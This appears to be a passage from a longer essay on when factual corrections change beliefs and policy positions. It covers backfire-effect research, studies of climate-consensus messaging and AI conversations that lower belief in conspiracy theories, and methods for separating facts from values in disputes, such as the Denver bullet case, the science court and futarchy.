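For several years, many people thought that corrections often made false beliefs stronger. The idea came from five experiments that Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler ran with undergraduates in 2005 and 2006 and published in 2010. The students read mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and some of the articles included a correction. In two of the experiments, the correction increased belief in the claim among the students most inclined to accept it. Nyhan and Reifler called this a "backfire effect".

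Other researchers looked for the effect and mostly failed to find it. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter tested corrections on 52 issues and never saw it, and none of the fact-checks in the study by Coppock and colleagues backfired. Nyhan (2021), in *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, now considers the effect extremely rare in practice and complains that journalists turned a result from two experiments into a general law of human nature.

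Nyhan also had to explain why false beliefs last so long if corrections work. In 2015, 42% of Americans still believed that American troops had found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, more than a decade after the US government concluded that Iraq had no significant stocks. Such beliefs last partly because the effects of corrections fade. After President Obama released his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans accepted that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 the figure had fallen back to where it started. Coppock and colleagues found that about two-thirds of a fact-check's effect remained after a week, and half after more than two weeks.

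Corrections also often fail to reach the people who need them. Before the 2016 election, only 3% of Americans who read a fact-checked article from an untrustworthy website also read the fact-check. People also keep hearing the false claim from politicians and commentators they trust. Nyhan therefore thinks discouraging leaders from spreading false claims would do more good than continuing to send the public corrections.

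Researchers disagree about whether corrections work on scientific subjects. Chan and Albarracín combined 75 studies and concluded that attempts to debunk scientific misinformation had, on average, not succeeded. In *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025) objected that this result came from averaging two different kinds of effect. Chan and Albarracín (2025) replied in the same journal. If Butler and colleagues are right, corrections improve factual beliefs about science, as they generally do on other subjects.

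### Inequality and the estate tax

On taxes, one correction changed both a belief and a position. Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution?*, surveyed about 4,000 Americans online. Half of them, chosen at random, first used an interactive page that showed where their household stood in the income distribution and what it would have earned if incomes had grown equally since 1980. The page also showed that periods of high taxes on top incomes had coincided with strong economic growth, and that only a small share of people leave enough at death to owe the estate tax.

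| Share who agreed | Without the information | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 29% | 39% |
| Taxes on millionaires should rise | 74% | 79% |
| The minimum wage should rise | 69% | 72% |
| The estate tax should rise | 17% | 53% |
| I would petition my senator to raise the estate tax | 23% | 30% |
| The government usually does what is right | 16% | 13% |

The information made people much more concerned about inequality, but hardly changed their views on most policies that might reduce it. Support for food stamps, which help poor families buy groceries, did not rise significantly. The estate tax was the exception, probably because people had badly overestimated how many families pay it. Someone who opposes the tax because they think it falls on ordinary families loses that reason when they learn who pays it.

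The researchers tried to recontact 1,039 of the participants after a month, and 145 answered. Among them, 58% of the effect on support for the estate tax remained. The group was small and not random, but the result suggests that a correction can last when it removes someone's reason for a position.

### Telling people that scientists agree

Climate campaigners have often tried to correct misperceptions by telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change. *The Scientific Consensus on Climate Change as a Gateway Belief* (2015) reported that, in an American experiment, people who learned this became more likely to believe that climate change was real, human-caused and worrying, and that those beliefs in turn led to more support for public action.

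Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, tested the message on a much wider group of 10,527 participants on six continents. Before reading it, participants underestimated the level of agreement among scientists by about 12 points on average. The researchers then compared people who read the message with people who read an unrelated one.

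| Outcome | Effect, in standard deviations | How often a random reader of the message would score higher than a random non-reader |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 | about 63% |
| Belief that people are causing climate change | 0.10 | about 53% |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 | about 51% |
| Support for public action | 0.02 | about 51% |

The last column would show 50% if the message had made no difference. People's estimates of scientific agreement moved substantially towards the true figure, but their own belief that humans are responsible for climate change moved only about a fifth as much. Support for public action moved only about a fifth as much as that belief, a change too small to distinguish from zero. A second version of the message, which added that 88% of experts call climate change a crisis, did no better.

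People on the right and people who distrusted climate scientists corrected their estimates of scientific agreement more than others did, mainly because they had started further from the truth. This counts against the idea that people refuse any climate fact that doesn't suit their side. But a person can learn that 97% of climate scientists hold a view and still think those scientists are wrong, just as they can learn that most voters favour a tax and still disagree with the majority.

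The participants were volunteers, mostly from cities, and two-thirds had university degrees, so the results may not hold for whole populations. The tiny effect on policy views is still unsurprising, because belief in human-caused climate change explained little of the variation in support for climate policy in a 20-country survey by Dechezleprêtre and colleagues.

### Conversations with an AI

Facts may change people's beliefs more than studies of short messages suggest, because short messages seldom address a person's own reasons for a belief. In a 2024 study by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and explained why, and an AI model responded to those reasons and argued against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by about a fifth on average, and the drop lasted for at least two months.

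People might have been persuaded because they thought the AI was neutral, because it was polite, or because its long answers wore them down. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested these explanations in *Just the Facts* by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were in a conspiracy theory they believed, before and after talking to GPT-4. Most started at around 80.

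| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI aimed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI kept its replies short | 13.8 |
| The researchers presented it as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI had to persuade without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the version without facts was clearly less persuasive. The drop was large, even though the AI told more stories and appealed more to empathy. The experiment could detect only differences of about 6 points or more, so the other features may have smaller effects that it missed.

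A second experiment with 903 people used a newer model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after a conversation about the theory, and by 1.4 after a conversation about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs. A single message answering the person's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. Belief also fell among people whose friends and family largely shared their theory, by about 7 points more than among similar people who had the unrelated conversation. This drop is hard to explain if people hold such beliefs only to show loyalty to their group.

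Most of these believers still believed after being given the facts. Of those who started above 50, 23% ended below it after the conversation, compared with 1.5% after an unrelated conversation. The participants had also agreed to take part in a study, while someone who distrusts an AI model can refuse to talk to it. Still, the effect was large even among participants with little trust in AI.

Costello and colleagues suggest that people could do about as well if they had the same evidence. Few have it, because believers in one theory may rely on dozens of claims about photographs, dates or chemical traces that their friends have never heard of.

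These experiments measured belief in factual claims about secret plots, and they show that even strongly held factual beliefs respond to good evidence. They did not measure positions on policy, so they don't show whether someone who stops believing that a drug company hid a cure would also change their mind about how the government should regulate drug companies.

### A weekend with the evidence

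A deliberative poll gives people much more than a correction does. The organisers survey a random sample of the public, bring them together with briefing materials and moderators, let them question experts, and then survey them again. The political scientist James Fishkin developed the method to find out what the public would think if it had a good chance to consider the issues.

For America in One Room, Fishkin and colleagues brought more than 500 registered voters to Texas for a long weekend in September 2019 to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. A control group answered the same survey questions without attending. Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on many of the proposals that had divided them most. For example, Republicans became much less likely to want undocumented immigrants to go home before applying to come legally, and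 Democrats became somewhat less supportive of expensive new programmes.

Nearly a thousand people took part in an online climate edition in 2021. They changed their views on most of the proposals they discussed, usually in favour of doing more to cut emissions. Republicans moved too, though a wide gap between the parties remained.

Participants' positions moved further in these events than in experiments that used a short message, but it is hard to know how much of the change came from facts. The participants also heard arguments about values, met people whose lives a policy would affect, and may have wanted to get along with the others at their table. A Republican who had coffee with an undocumented immigrant's cousin might have learned something about how such families live, or come to care more about them.

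The evidence on whether the changes last is mixed. About a year after the Texas weekend, participants still voted differently from the control group, which Fishkin and colleagues attributed to the participants' greater interest in politics. But the effects of an earlier British event, in which people spent a weekend with experts on crime and prisons, had disappeared ten months later, according to Kuziemko and colleagues.

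### Why a position may stay put

When a correction changes a belief but not the position, the position may never have depended on that fact. The counterfactual question can sometimes reveal this in advance. But the fact may also have mattered, and the correction may not have been large enough to change the conclusion. In the town with the flood barrier, resident B put the chance of a flood at 10% and voted to build. B's vote depends entirely on that chance, but even a large correction might not change it. If flood records lowered B's estimate to 6%, B would still vote to build, because the barrier is worth its cost whenever the chance is above 5%.

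If corrections fail because they are too small, people who were badly wrong should change their positions more than people who were nearly right. Hopkins and colleagues tested this with 671 people from their 2010 experiments. The group that guessed highest typically thought immigrants made up half the country's population, about four times the true share. Learning the truth changed their views on immigration no more than it changed the views of people who had guessed about right. The researchers suspected that many people dislike immigration for other reasons and then choose a number to match.

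That is good evidence that the number of immigrants was not the reason, but other facts might still matter. According to Good Authority, support for immigration rose in another study that gave people a broader set of facts, including how well immigrants do economically and learn the language. Rovelo and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Ingar Haaland and Christopher Roth as a notable exception to the usual muted results. Haaland and Roth told people about research that found immigration did no harm to American workers' jobs or pay. People who worry about wages have reason to relax if they learn that wages have not suffered, but not if they learn only that there are fewer immigrants than they thought.

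Correcting a belief that sounds relevant does not always change attitudes, though. In *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes?*, Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026) corrected Americans' beliefs about how much welfare Mexican immigrants use, and attitudes to immigration again hardly changed. They attribute this to motivated reasoning and "shifting goalposts", though someone who moves on to another argument may have had several reasons all along.

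A position can also depend on more than one factual belief. Suppose someone values a large cut in inequality at 100, thinks a tax rise has a 5% chance of achieving it, and rates the tax's drawbacks at 10. The expected benefit is 5, so they oppose the tax. Learning that inequality is much worse than they thought might raise the 100 to 140, but the expected benefit would still be only 7. Persuading them that the tax had a 15% chance of working would raise the expected benefit to 15 and change their mind, even if they cared no more about inequality than before.

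Kuziemko and colleagues found some evidence for this explanation. Their participants had very little trust in the government, and 89% agreed that politicians in Washington work to enrich themselves and their biggest donors. In a follow-up experiment, they lowered trust further by asking about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. Support then fell for every anti-poverty policy except the minimum wage, which employers pay. In another experiment, they described a poor family's situation and showed what the minimum wage and food stamps provide. Support rose for most of the programmes, but a similar description without the programme information had almost no effect.

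People may also accept a fact but explain it in a way that protects their position. Surveys during the Iraq war found that Democrats and Republicans both revised their factual beliefs as events unfolded, but drew different conclusions from them. Nyhan and colleagues looked for this kind of reinterpretation in their crime experiment, for instance whether Trump's supporters would credit tougher policing for the fall in crime, but did not find it.

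For the climate message, the small size of the correction seems to matter more. Learning that more scientists agree than you thought gives you some reason to believe them, and that gives you some reason to support a policy. If each step passes on only a fifth of the change, your support for the policy changes little, even if your position depends on the facts. Većkalov and colleagues concluded that a single message was probably not enough to shift views on major policies. Shifting them would take stronger evidence, or evidence more directly relevant to the decision, such as whether the policy works and who pays for it.

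### Facts that reach officials first

Research can affect policy without first persuading the public. During the 2009 debate over American health reform, a false rumour spread that the law would create "death panels", and Congress dropped a plan for Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, to pay for voluntary conversations about end-of-life care. Officials later withdrew a regulation with the same aim because they feared more controversy, but they introduced the payments in 2015 without needing to correct everyone who had believed the rumour.

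Courts can make facts matter to people who would rather ignore them. An agency that has to defend its decision before a judge takes a risk if it relies on a claim that the scientific record contradicts, whatever most voters think. The EPA probably recognised this when it dropped its attack on climate science. But judges can hold officials to the evidence only when the law makes the decision depend on it, and whether the law does so depends partly on legislators' values.

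## How can a dispute be run so that evidence settles what it can?

Judges review an agency's use of evidence only after the agency has made a decision. Some researchers have tried to organise disputes before that point, so that experts answer the factual questions while the public or its representatives decide what matters. The best-known attempt grew out of an argument about police bullets in Denver in 1974.

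The Denver police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones, which they said would flatten on impact. They expected the new bullets to be better at stopping a wounded person from shooting back and less likely to ricochet. The American Civil Liberties Union, minority groups and other opponents replied that these were outlawed "dum-dum" bullets that caused far worse injuries. The legal objection was weak. *An Evaluation of Police Handgun Ammunition*, a 1975 federal report, gives the usual answer that the Hague Convention allows only fully jacketed bullets, so the traditional police bullet broke its rules too.

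*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) quotes Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman, two psychologists who studied the dispute over which bullet the police should use and then helped to end it. People had privately chosen a bullet and then defended it in public, and both sides had called in ballistics experts. But the choice combined two questions, what a bullet ought to do and what each bullet actually does. Policymakers ended up judging ballistics and ballistics experts ended up judging policy, each without the relevant expertise.

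Hammond and Adelman separated the two questions. They found out from the policymakers which effects of a bullet mattered to them, and there were three:

- stopping effectiveness, the probability that someone hit in the torso could not return fire
- the probability of serious injury
- the probability of harm to bystanders

Ballistics experts then rated the bullets on each effect. Hammond and Adelman multiplied the ratings by weights for how much each effect mattered and added up the results.

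The ratings showed that a more effective bullet need not be more harmful. A bullet's power to stop someone depends largely on the width of the entry wound, while the risks of serious injury and of harm to bystanders depend largely on how far it penetrates. The policymakers could not agree on how to weight these three effects, so Hammond and Adelman suggested weighting them equally. The bullet they identified this way was better at stopping people than the old one and less likely to cause serious injury or hit a bystander. It was also less likely to injure than the bullet the police had recommended. The city council and all the other parties accepted it, and the police began to use it.

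Equal weights in effect counted harm about twice as heavily as stopping effectiveness, because the experts' ratings for serious injury and harm to bystanders rose and fell almost exactly together. That may be right, since the person shot and the bystander are different people, but nobody had voted for it. It resulted from how the policymakers had divided up the effects.

Dawes notes that all but eight of the bullets were worse than some other bullet on either stopping effectiveness or harm, and no better on the other measure. Any set of weights would have picked one of those eight, so the experts' ratings could eliminate the rest without anyone agreeing on values. This helps explain why the officials' disagreement about weights caused so little trouble.

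### How one option can suit both sides

In a hypothetical example of the method, experts score each of three bullets from 0 to 100 on stopping effectiveness and on safety, meaning avoiding injury and harm to bystanders. A police officer gives stopping effectiveness 70% of the weight and safety 30%, and a critic does the reverse.

| Bullet | Stopping | Safety | Officer's total | Critic's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
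| Old round-nosed | 20 | 50 | 29 | 41 |
| Hollow-point | 80 | 20 | 62 | 38 |
| Third bullet | 70 | 60 | 67 | 63 |

The officer would choose the hollow-point over the old bullet, and the critic would do the opposite, but both prefer the third bullet to either. It beats the old one on both effects, and only someone who gave stopping more than 80% of the weight would prefer the hollow-point to it. They still have different values, but the difference no longer affects which bullet they choose.

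This depends on luck as well as method. If the third bullet had scored 30 for stopping and 45 for safety, the officer would have gone back to the hollow-point and the critic to the old bullet.

Dawes gives a way to see when weights matter. Suppose one person counts stopping twice as much as safety and another does the opposite. If the bullets' scores on the two effects are unrelated, the two people's totals have a correlation of 0.80, so they rank the bullets similarly. Dawes notes that this agreement may not hold when bullets that score well on one effect tend to score badly on the other. If the correlation between stopping and safety is −0.5, the correlation between the two people's totals falls to 0.5, and at −0.8 it is zero. Long political disputes are probably often like this, because people soon drop options that are worse in every way, and those that remain tend to be good for one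 aim and bad for another.

Hammond had another reason to combine ratings and weights by arithmetic. A formula applies the same weights every time, so it removes disagreements caused by people applying their methods inconsistently. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond’s contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, describe laboratory experiments on pairs of people who had learned conflicting ways of judging the same cases. The pairs discussed each case until they agreed, privately reconsidered their own answers, and then saw the correct one. Over many cases, their methods became more alike, but they went on disagreeing because each applied the new method less consistently. In 1976 the psychologist Berndt Brehmer concluded that this inconsistency caused more of the conflict than real differences in method did.

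Formulas can also be more accurate than people. In five studies that Dawes reports, adding up the relevant factors with equal weights predicted outcomes better than the average human judge. For graduate students' grades at the University of Illinois, the equal-weight predictions had a correlation of 0.60 with the actual grades, compared with 0.33 for the judges' predictions. But those predictions could be checked against the grades students eventually got, and there is no comparable way to check the weights the officer and the critic give to safety.

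### Other ways to divide the work

Denver's is one of several designs that ask different people for the facts and the values.

| Design | Who supplies the facts | Who supplies the values | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denver method | experts rate the effects of each option | policymakers weight the effects | the list leaves out an effect that matters |
| Science court | rival experts argue before scientists who act as judges | officials or voters, using the judges' report | one side refuses to take part |
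| Futarchy | people bet on what each policy would lead to | voters or their representatives choose a measure of success | the bets reflect something other than the policy's effect |
| Adviser who lays out options | the adviser | whoever has to decide | the adviser leaves out a good option |

#### The science court

In 1967 the American physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed what became known as the science court. Experts on opposite sides of a technical controversy would argue before impartial scientists from neighbouring fields, who would report only on the facts.

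The American sociologist Allan Mazur tested whether anyone could get opposing experts to say which facts they disagreed about. In *Separating Disputes over Facts from Disputes over Values*, Mazur, Marino and Becker argue that identifying these disagreements doesn't require a perfect separation of fact and value. A factual claim can still contain values if everyone in the dispute shares them. A referee needs only to separate questions such as how many cancers a year a nuclear plant would cause from questions such as how many would be acceptable in return for its electricity.

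A bigger problem is that people in a heated dispute tend to word their claims so that nobody can refute them. Someone could claim, for example, that drinking five gallons of apple juice a year harms people. Judges could reject this only by checking every possible kind of harm, so their report might cast doubt on a harmless drink. One scientist who opposed supersonic aircraft wanted a science court to consider whether they might reduce the ozone layer by "up to 20 percent", a claim that any reduction at all would confirm.

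Mazur chose a controversy over very high-voltage power lines in New York and Minnesota. Some opponents feared the lines' electromagnetic fields, and some objected that power companies could force farmers to sell land. Andrew Marino and Robert Becker had criticised the lines at public hearings. Mazur wrote to them, and to four experts who had argued that the fields were not hazardous, offering to act as a neutral referee.

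Marino and Becker first claimed that such fields can cause "biological effects" in people, that the lines probably would, and that nobody could show these effects to be harmless. Most of the other experts called this vague and untestable. Marino and Becker then revised their claim, predicting that people exposed to the field of a specified 765-kilovolt line for as little as five years would be more likely to differ from unexposed people in growth, signs of stress, reaction time and several other measures. Two of the four experts found this specific enough to say they disagreed. A third wanted the strength of the field and a complete list of the measures, and the fourth did not comment. The exchange also cleared up a misunderstanding, as Marino and Becker had thought that one of the experts considered any biological effect impossible, but he told Mazur that he did not.

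Mazur considered the experiment largely successful. It involved only six experts, who took part by letter, and only one side wrote a list. But it shows that a referee can turn a vague accusation into a claim that a study could test.

The experts who defended the power lines then refused to debate them in a science court. One called the adversarial approach "anti-science", and others feared that a public hearing would make their opponents look credible or contradict the National Academy of Sciences. Mazur concluded that many technical controversies are mainly about political goals, but still thought a trustworthy report on the facts would be worthwhile because it could inform people who had not yet taken a side. The United States never set up a federal science court. Minnesota's governor proposed a science court on the power lines, but it was never held.

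#### Betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson, the economist who argued that values determine most policy opinions, has proposed a system called "futarchy" that would give people a financial reason to get the facts right. People would vote on values and bet on beliefs. In the town with the flood barrier, voters would first choose a measure of success, such as the town's total wealth in 20 years. They would have to decide whether that measure should count a loss twice when it falls on a household that cannot rebuild.

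People would then trade in two markets whose payouts depended on the measure. Trades in the first would stand only if the town built the barrier, and trades in the second only if it did not. Traders in the cancelled market would get their money back. The town would build the barrier if the price was higher in the first market.

Suppose the traders agreed with residents C and D that the chance of a flood was 4%. Prices would favour doing nothing if the measure counted every loss once, as C does, but building if it counted these losses twice, as D does. C and D would therefore argue about the measure. Anyone who thought they knew the river better than the traders could make money by betting on it.

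But the prices reflect what traders expect to happen if the town builds, which may differ from the barrier's effect. If traders suspect that the town will build only when officials have private evidence of danger, they will take a decision to build as a sign that the river is more dangerous than they thought. The price in the market for building could then be low even if the barrier would help. Hanson has suggested that this problem is smaller if people with inside information can trade on it before the decision.

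Rich traders might also try to distort prices to get the result they want. In laboratory markets that Hanson ran with colleagues, prices stayed about as accurate when some traders had a reason to distort them, but nobody knows whether that would hold with a national policy at stake. Traders who bet on the climate of 2120 would die before their bets paid out, so they would have to sell the bets to someone else. MetaDAO, a cryptocurrency organisation, has used a form of futarchy since 2023 and judges proposals by their expected effect on the price of its token. Its investors mostly want that price to rise, but few countries have a single number that their citizens agree on so easily.

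#### Advisers who don't choose

The American political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. distinguished several roles for scientific advisers in *The Honest Broker* (2007). In his example, a visitor asks where to eat. An "issue advocate" recommends a restaurant, while an "honest broker" describes all the restaurants, with their menus and prices, and leaves the visitor to choose. Pielke thinks the broker is most useful when people's values conflict or the facts are uncertain. When people share a goal and the facts can be established, as when a tornado is coming and everyone in the building wants to live, the adviser only needs to tell them where the tornado is.

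In *The Myth of Objective Scientists* (*Issues in Science and Technology*), Pielke reviewed Heather Douglas's work on values in science. Douglas had imagined an adviser dealing with a kind of air pollution that would be cheap to control. Pielke replied that governments would probably act in such a case even on uncertain evidence, and asked what the adviser should do if the controls were expensive, some groups would lose by them, and competent experts disagreed. Pielke thought Douglas's approach would make scientific advice more political.

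That challenge is fair, but an honest broker also has to judge which options to describe. If an adviser in Denver had carefully compared only the old bullet and the hollow-point and left the choice to the council, the advice would have looked neutral but omitted the kind of bullet that ended the dispute.

### Where the division breaks down

Experts make value judgements of their own when they measure effects and combine them. In The Hastings Center's *A Guided Tour through Inevitable Value Judgments*, Adam Finkel of the University of Pennsylvania discusses 65 such judgements in policy analysis. He was arguing against Brian Mannix of George Washington University, who sees cost-benefit analysis as a largely objective way to find out what the public values. Even scientists whose job is to keep facts and value judgements apart find it difficult. Shrader-Frechette reports in *Evaluating the Expertise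 of Experts* that in 1994 a National Research Council committee criticised recent National Academy of Sciences risk studies for failing to do so.

Denver partly avoided this problem because policymakers supplied the list of effects. But the list left out whether officers with a more effective bullet would be quicker to shoot, and how far minority groups trusted the police. Someone who cared mainly about those things could accept every rating and still think the process had ignored those concerns.

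In *Inserting the Public into Science*, Douglas (2005) would involve citizens in the technical analysis itself, so that the values in it reflect the public's. Connie Ozawa's *Recasting Science* (1991) contrasts "advocacy science" with approaches based on consensus. In joint fact-finding, a common approach of this kind, opponents choose the questions and the researchers together before anyone knows the answers. This takes time, and it would have failed in the power line dispute, where one side did not want a joint inquiry.

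People also form their weights while they learn the facts, as they seem to do in deliberative polls. Someone who sees photographs of gunshot wounds may decide that safety matters more than they had thought. But a person can also adjust the weights to get the answer they want. If the officer in the table raised the weight on stopping from 70% to 85%, the hollow-point would win by 71 to 68.5. One safeguard is to ask for weights before anyone sees the ratings, and to let people change them afterwards if they explain why. The officer may have a good reason for the change, and this rule lets the critic ask what it is.

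Someone who loses the argument about weights can still attack the ratings. This is useful when the ratings are wrong. The Denver ratings, for example, were experts' judgements, which records of later shootings could have contradicted. But attacking the ratings is also an easy way to keep fighting over values. Hammond, Harvey and Hastie (1992) argue in *Making Better Use of Scientific Knowledge* that people fail to separate facts from values partly because they don't handle scientific uncertainty explicitly, and that this wastes knowledge and causes unnecessary dispute.

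For example, the experts might be unsure of the third bullet's stopping score in the table. The officer should prefer it to the hollow-point if the score is above about 63. The critic should prefer it to the other two at any score, because the critic gives its safety alone more points than either of the others gets in total. If the experts are confident that the score is between 65 and 75, more tests cannot change either person's choice. The two sides could also agree in advance on what evidence would reopen the question, such as the results of the next 20 shootings.

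### When only values are left

Residents C and D agree that the chance of a flood is 4% but still disagree about the barrier, so they could look for a compromise. Suppose a lower barrier would cost 3 million and prevent 100 million of damage to poor households. C, who counts each loss once, would value it at 4 million, a gain of 1 million. D, who counts poor households' losses twice, would value it at 8 million, a gain of 5 million. D would see a gain of 6 million from the full barrier, but C would see a loss of 2 million. They still disagree about how much poor households' losses matter, but both would rather have the lower barrier than none.

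Bargaining can work when people disagree about several things and care about them to different degrees. The union in the wage dispute might accept a smaller raise in exchange for a promise of no layoffs, if workers fear losing their jobs more than the company minds making the promise. To find such a trade, each side needs to know what the other values, and what the other side values is a question of fact. Hammond's group studied how well negotiators could predict which settlements the other side would prefer.

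Some people refuse to trade a value for any amount of money. In a study published in 2007, Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran and colleagues surveyed Israelis and Palestinians about possible peace deals. Among those who treated an issue such as land as sacred, adding money to a deal increased opposition to it. Opposition fell when the other side made a symbolic concession, such as giving up a claim it also held sacred.

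Voting can settle what a town does even when nobody will compromise, but the result may depend on how the vote is organised. Suppose a third of the voters rank no barrier first, then the low one, then the full one. Another third rank the low barrier first, then the full one, then none. The rest want the full barrier, but would rather have none than a low one, because they think a low one would waste money. Two-thirds of the voters then prefer no barrier to the low one, two-thirds prefer the low one to the full one, and two-thirds prefer the full one to none. Each voter's preferences are consistent, but the majority's run in a circle, so whoever sets the order of the votes can decide the result.

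Sometimes people can go on disagreeing and each act on their own view. If shops label genetically modified food, those who object to it can avoid it and everyone else can buy it. A town can't do this with a flood barrier, because the barrier protects the people who voted against it too. Letting each side choose also won't satisfy someone who thinks the other side's choices harm a third party. A person who believes that a fetus has the same right to life as a child won't accept letting each woman decide about abortion as neutral, because to them it gives the other side what it wants.
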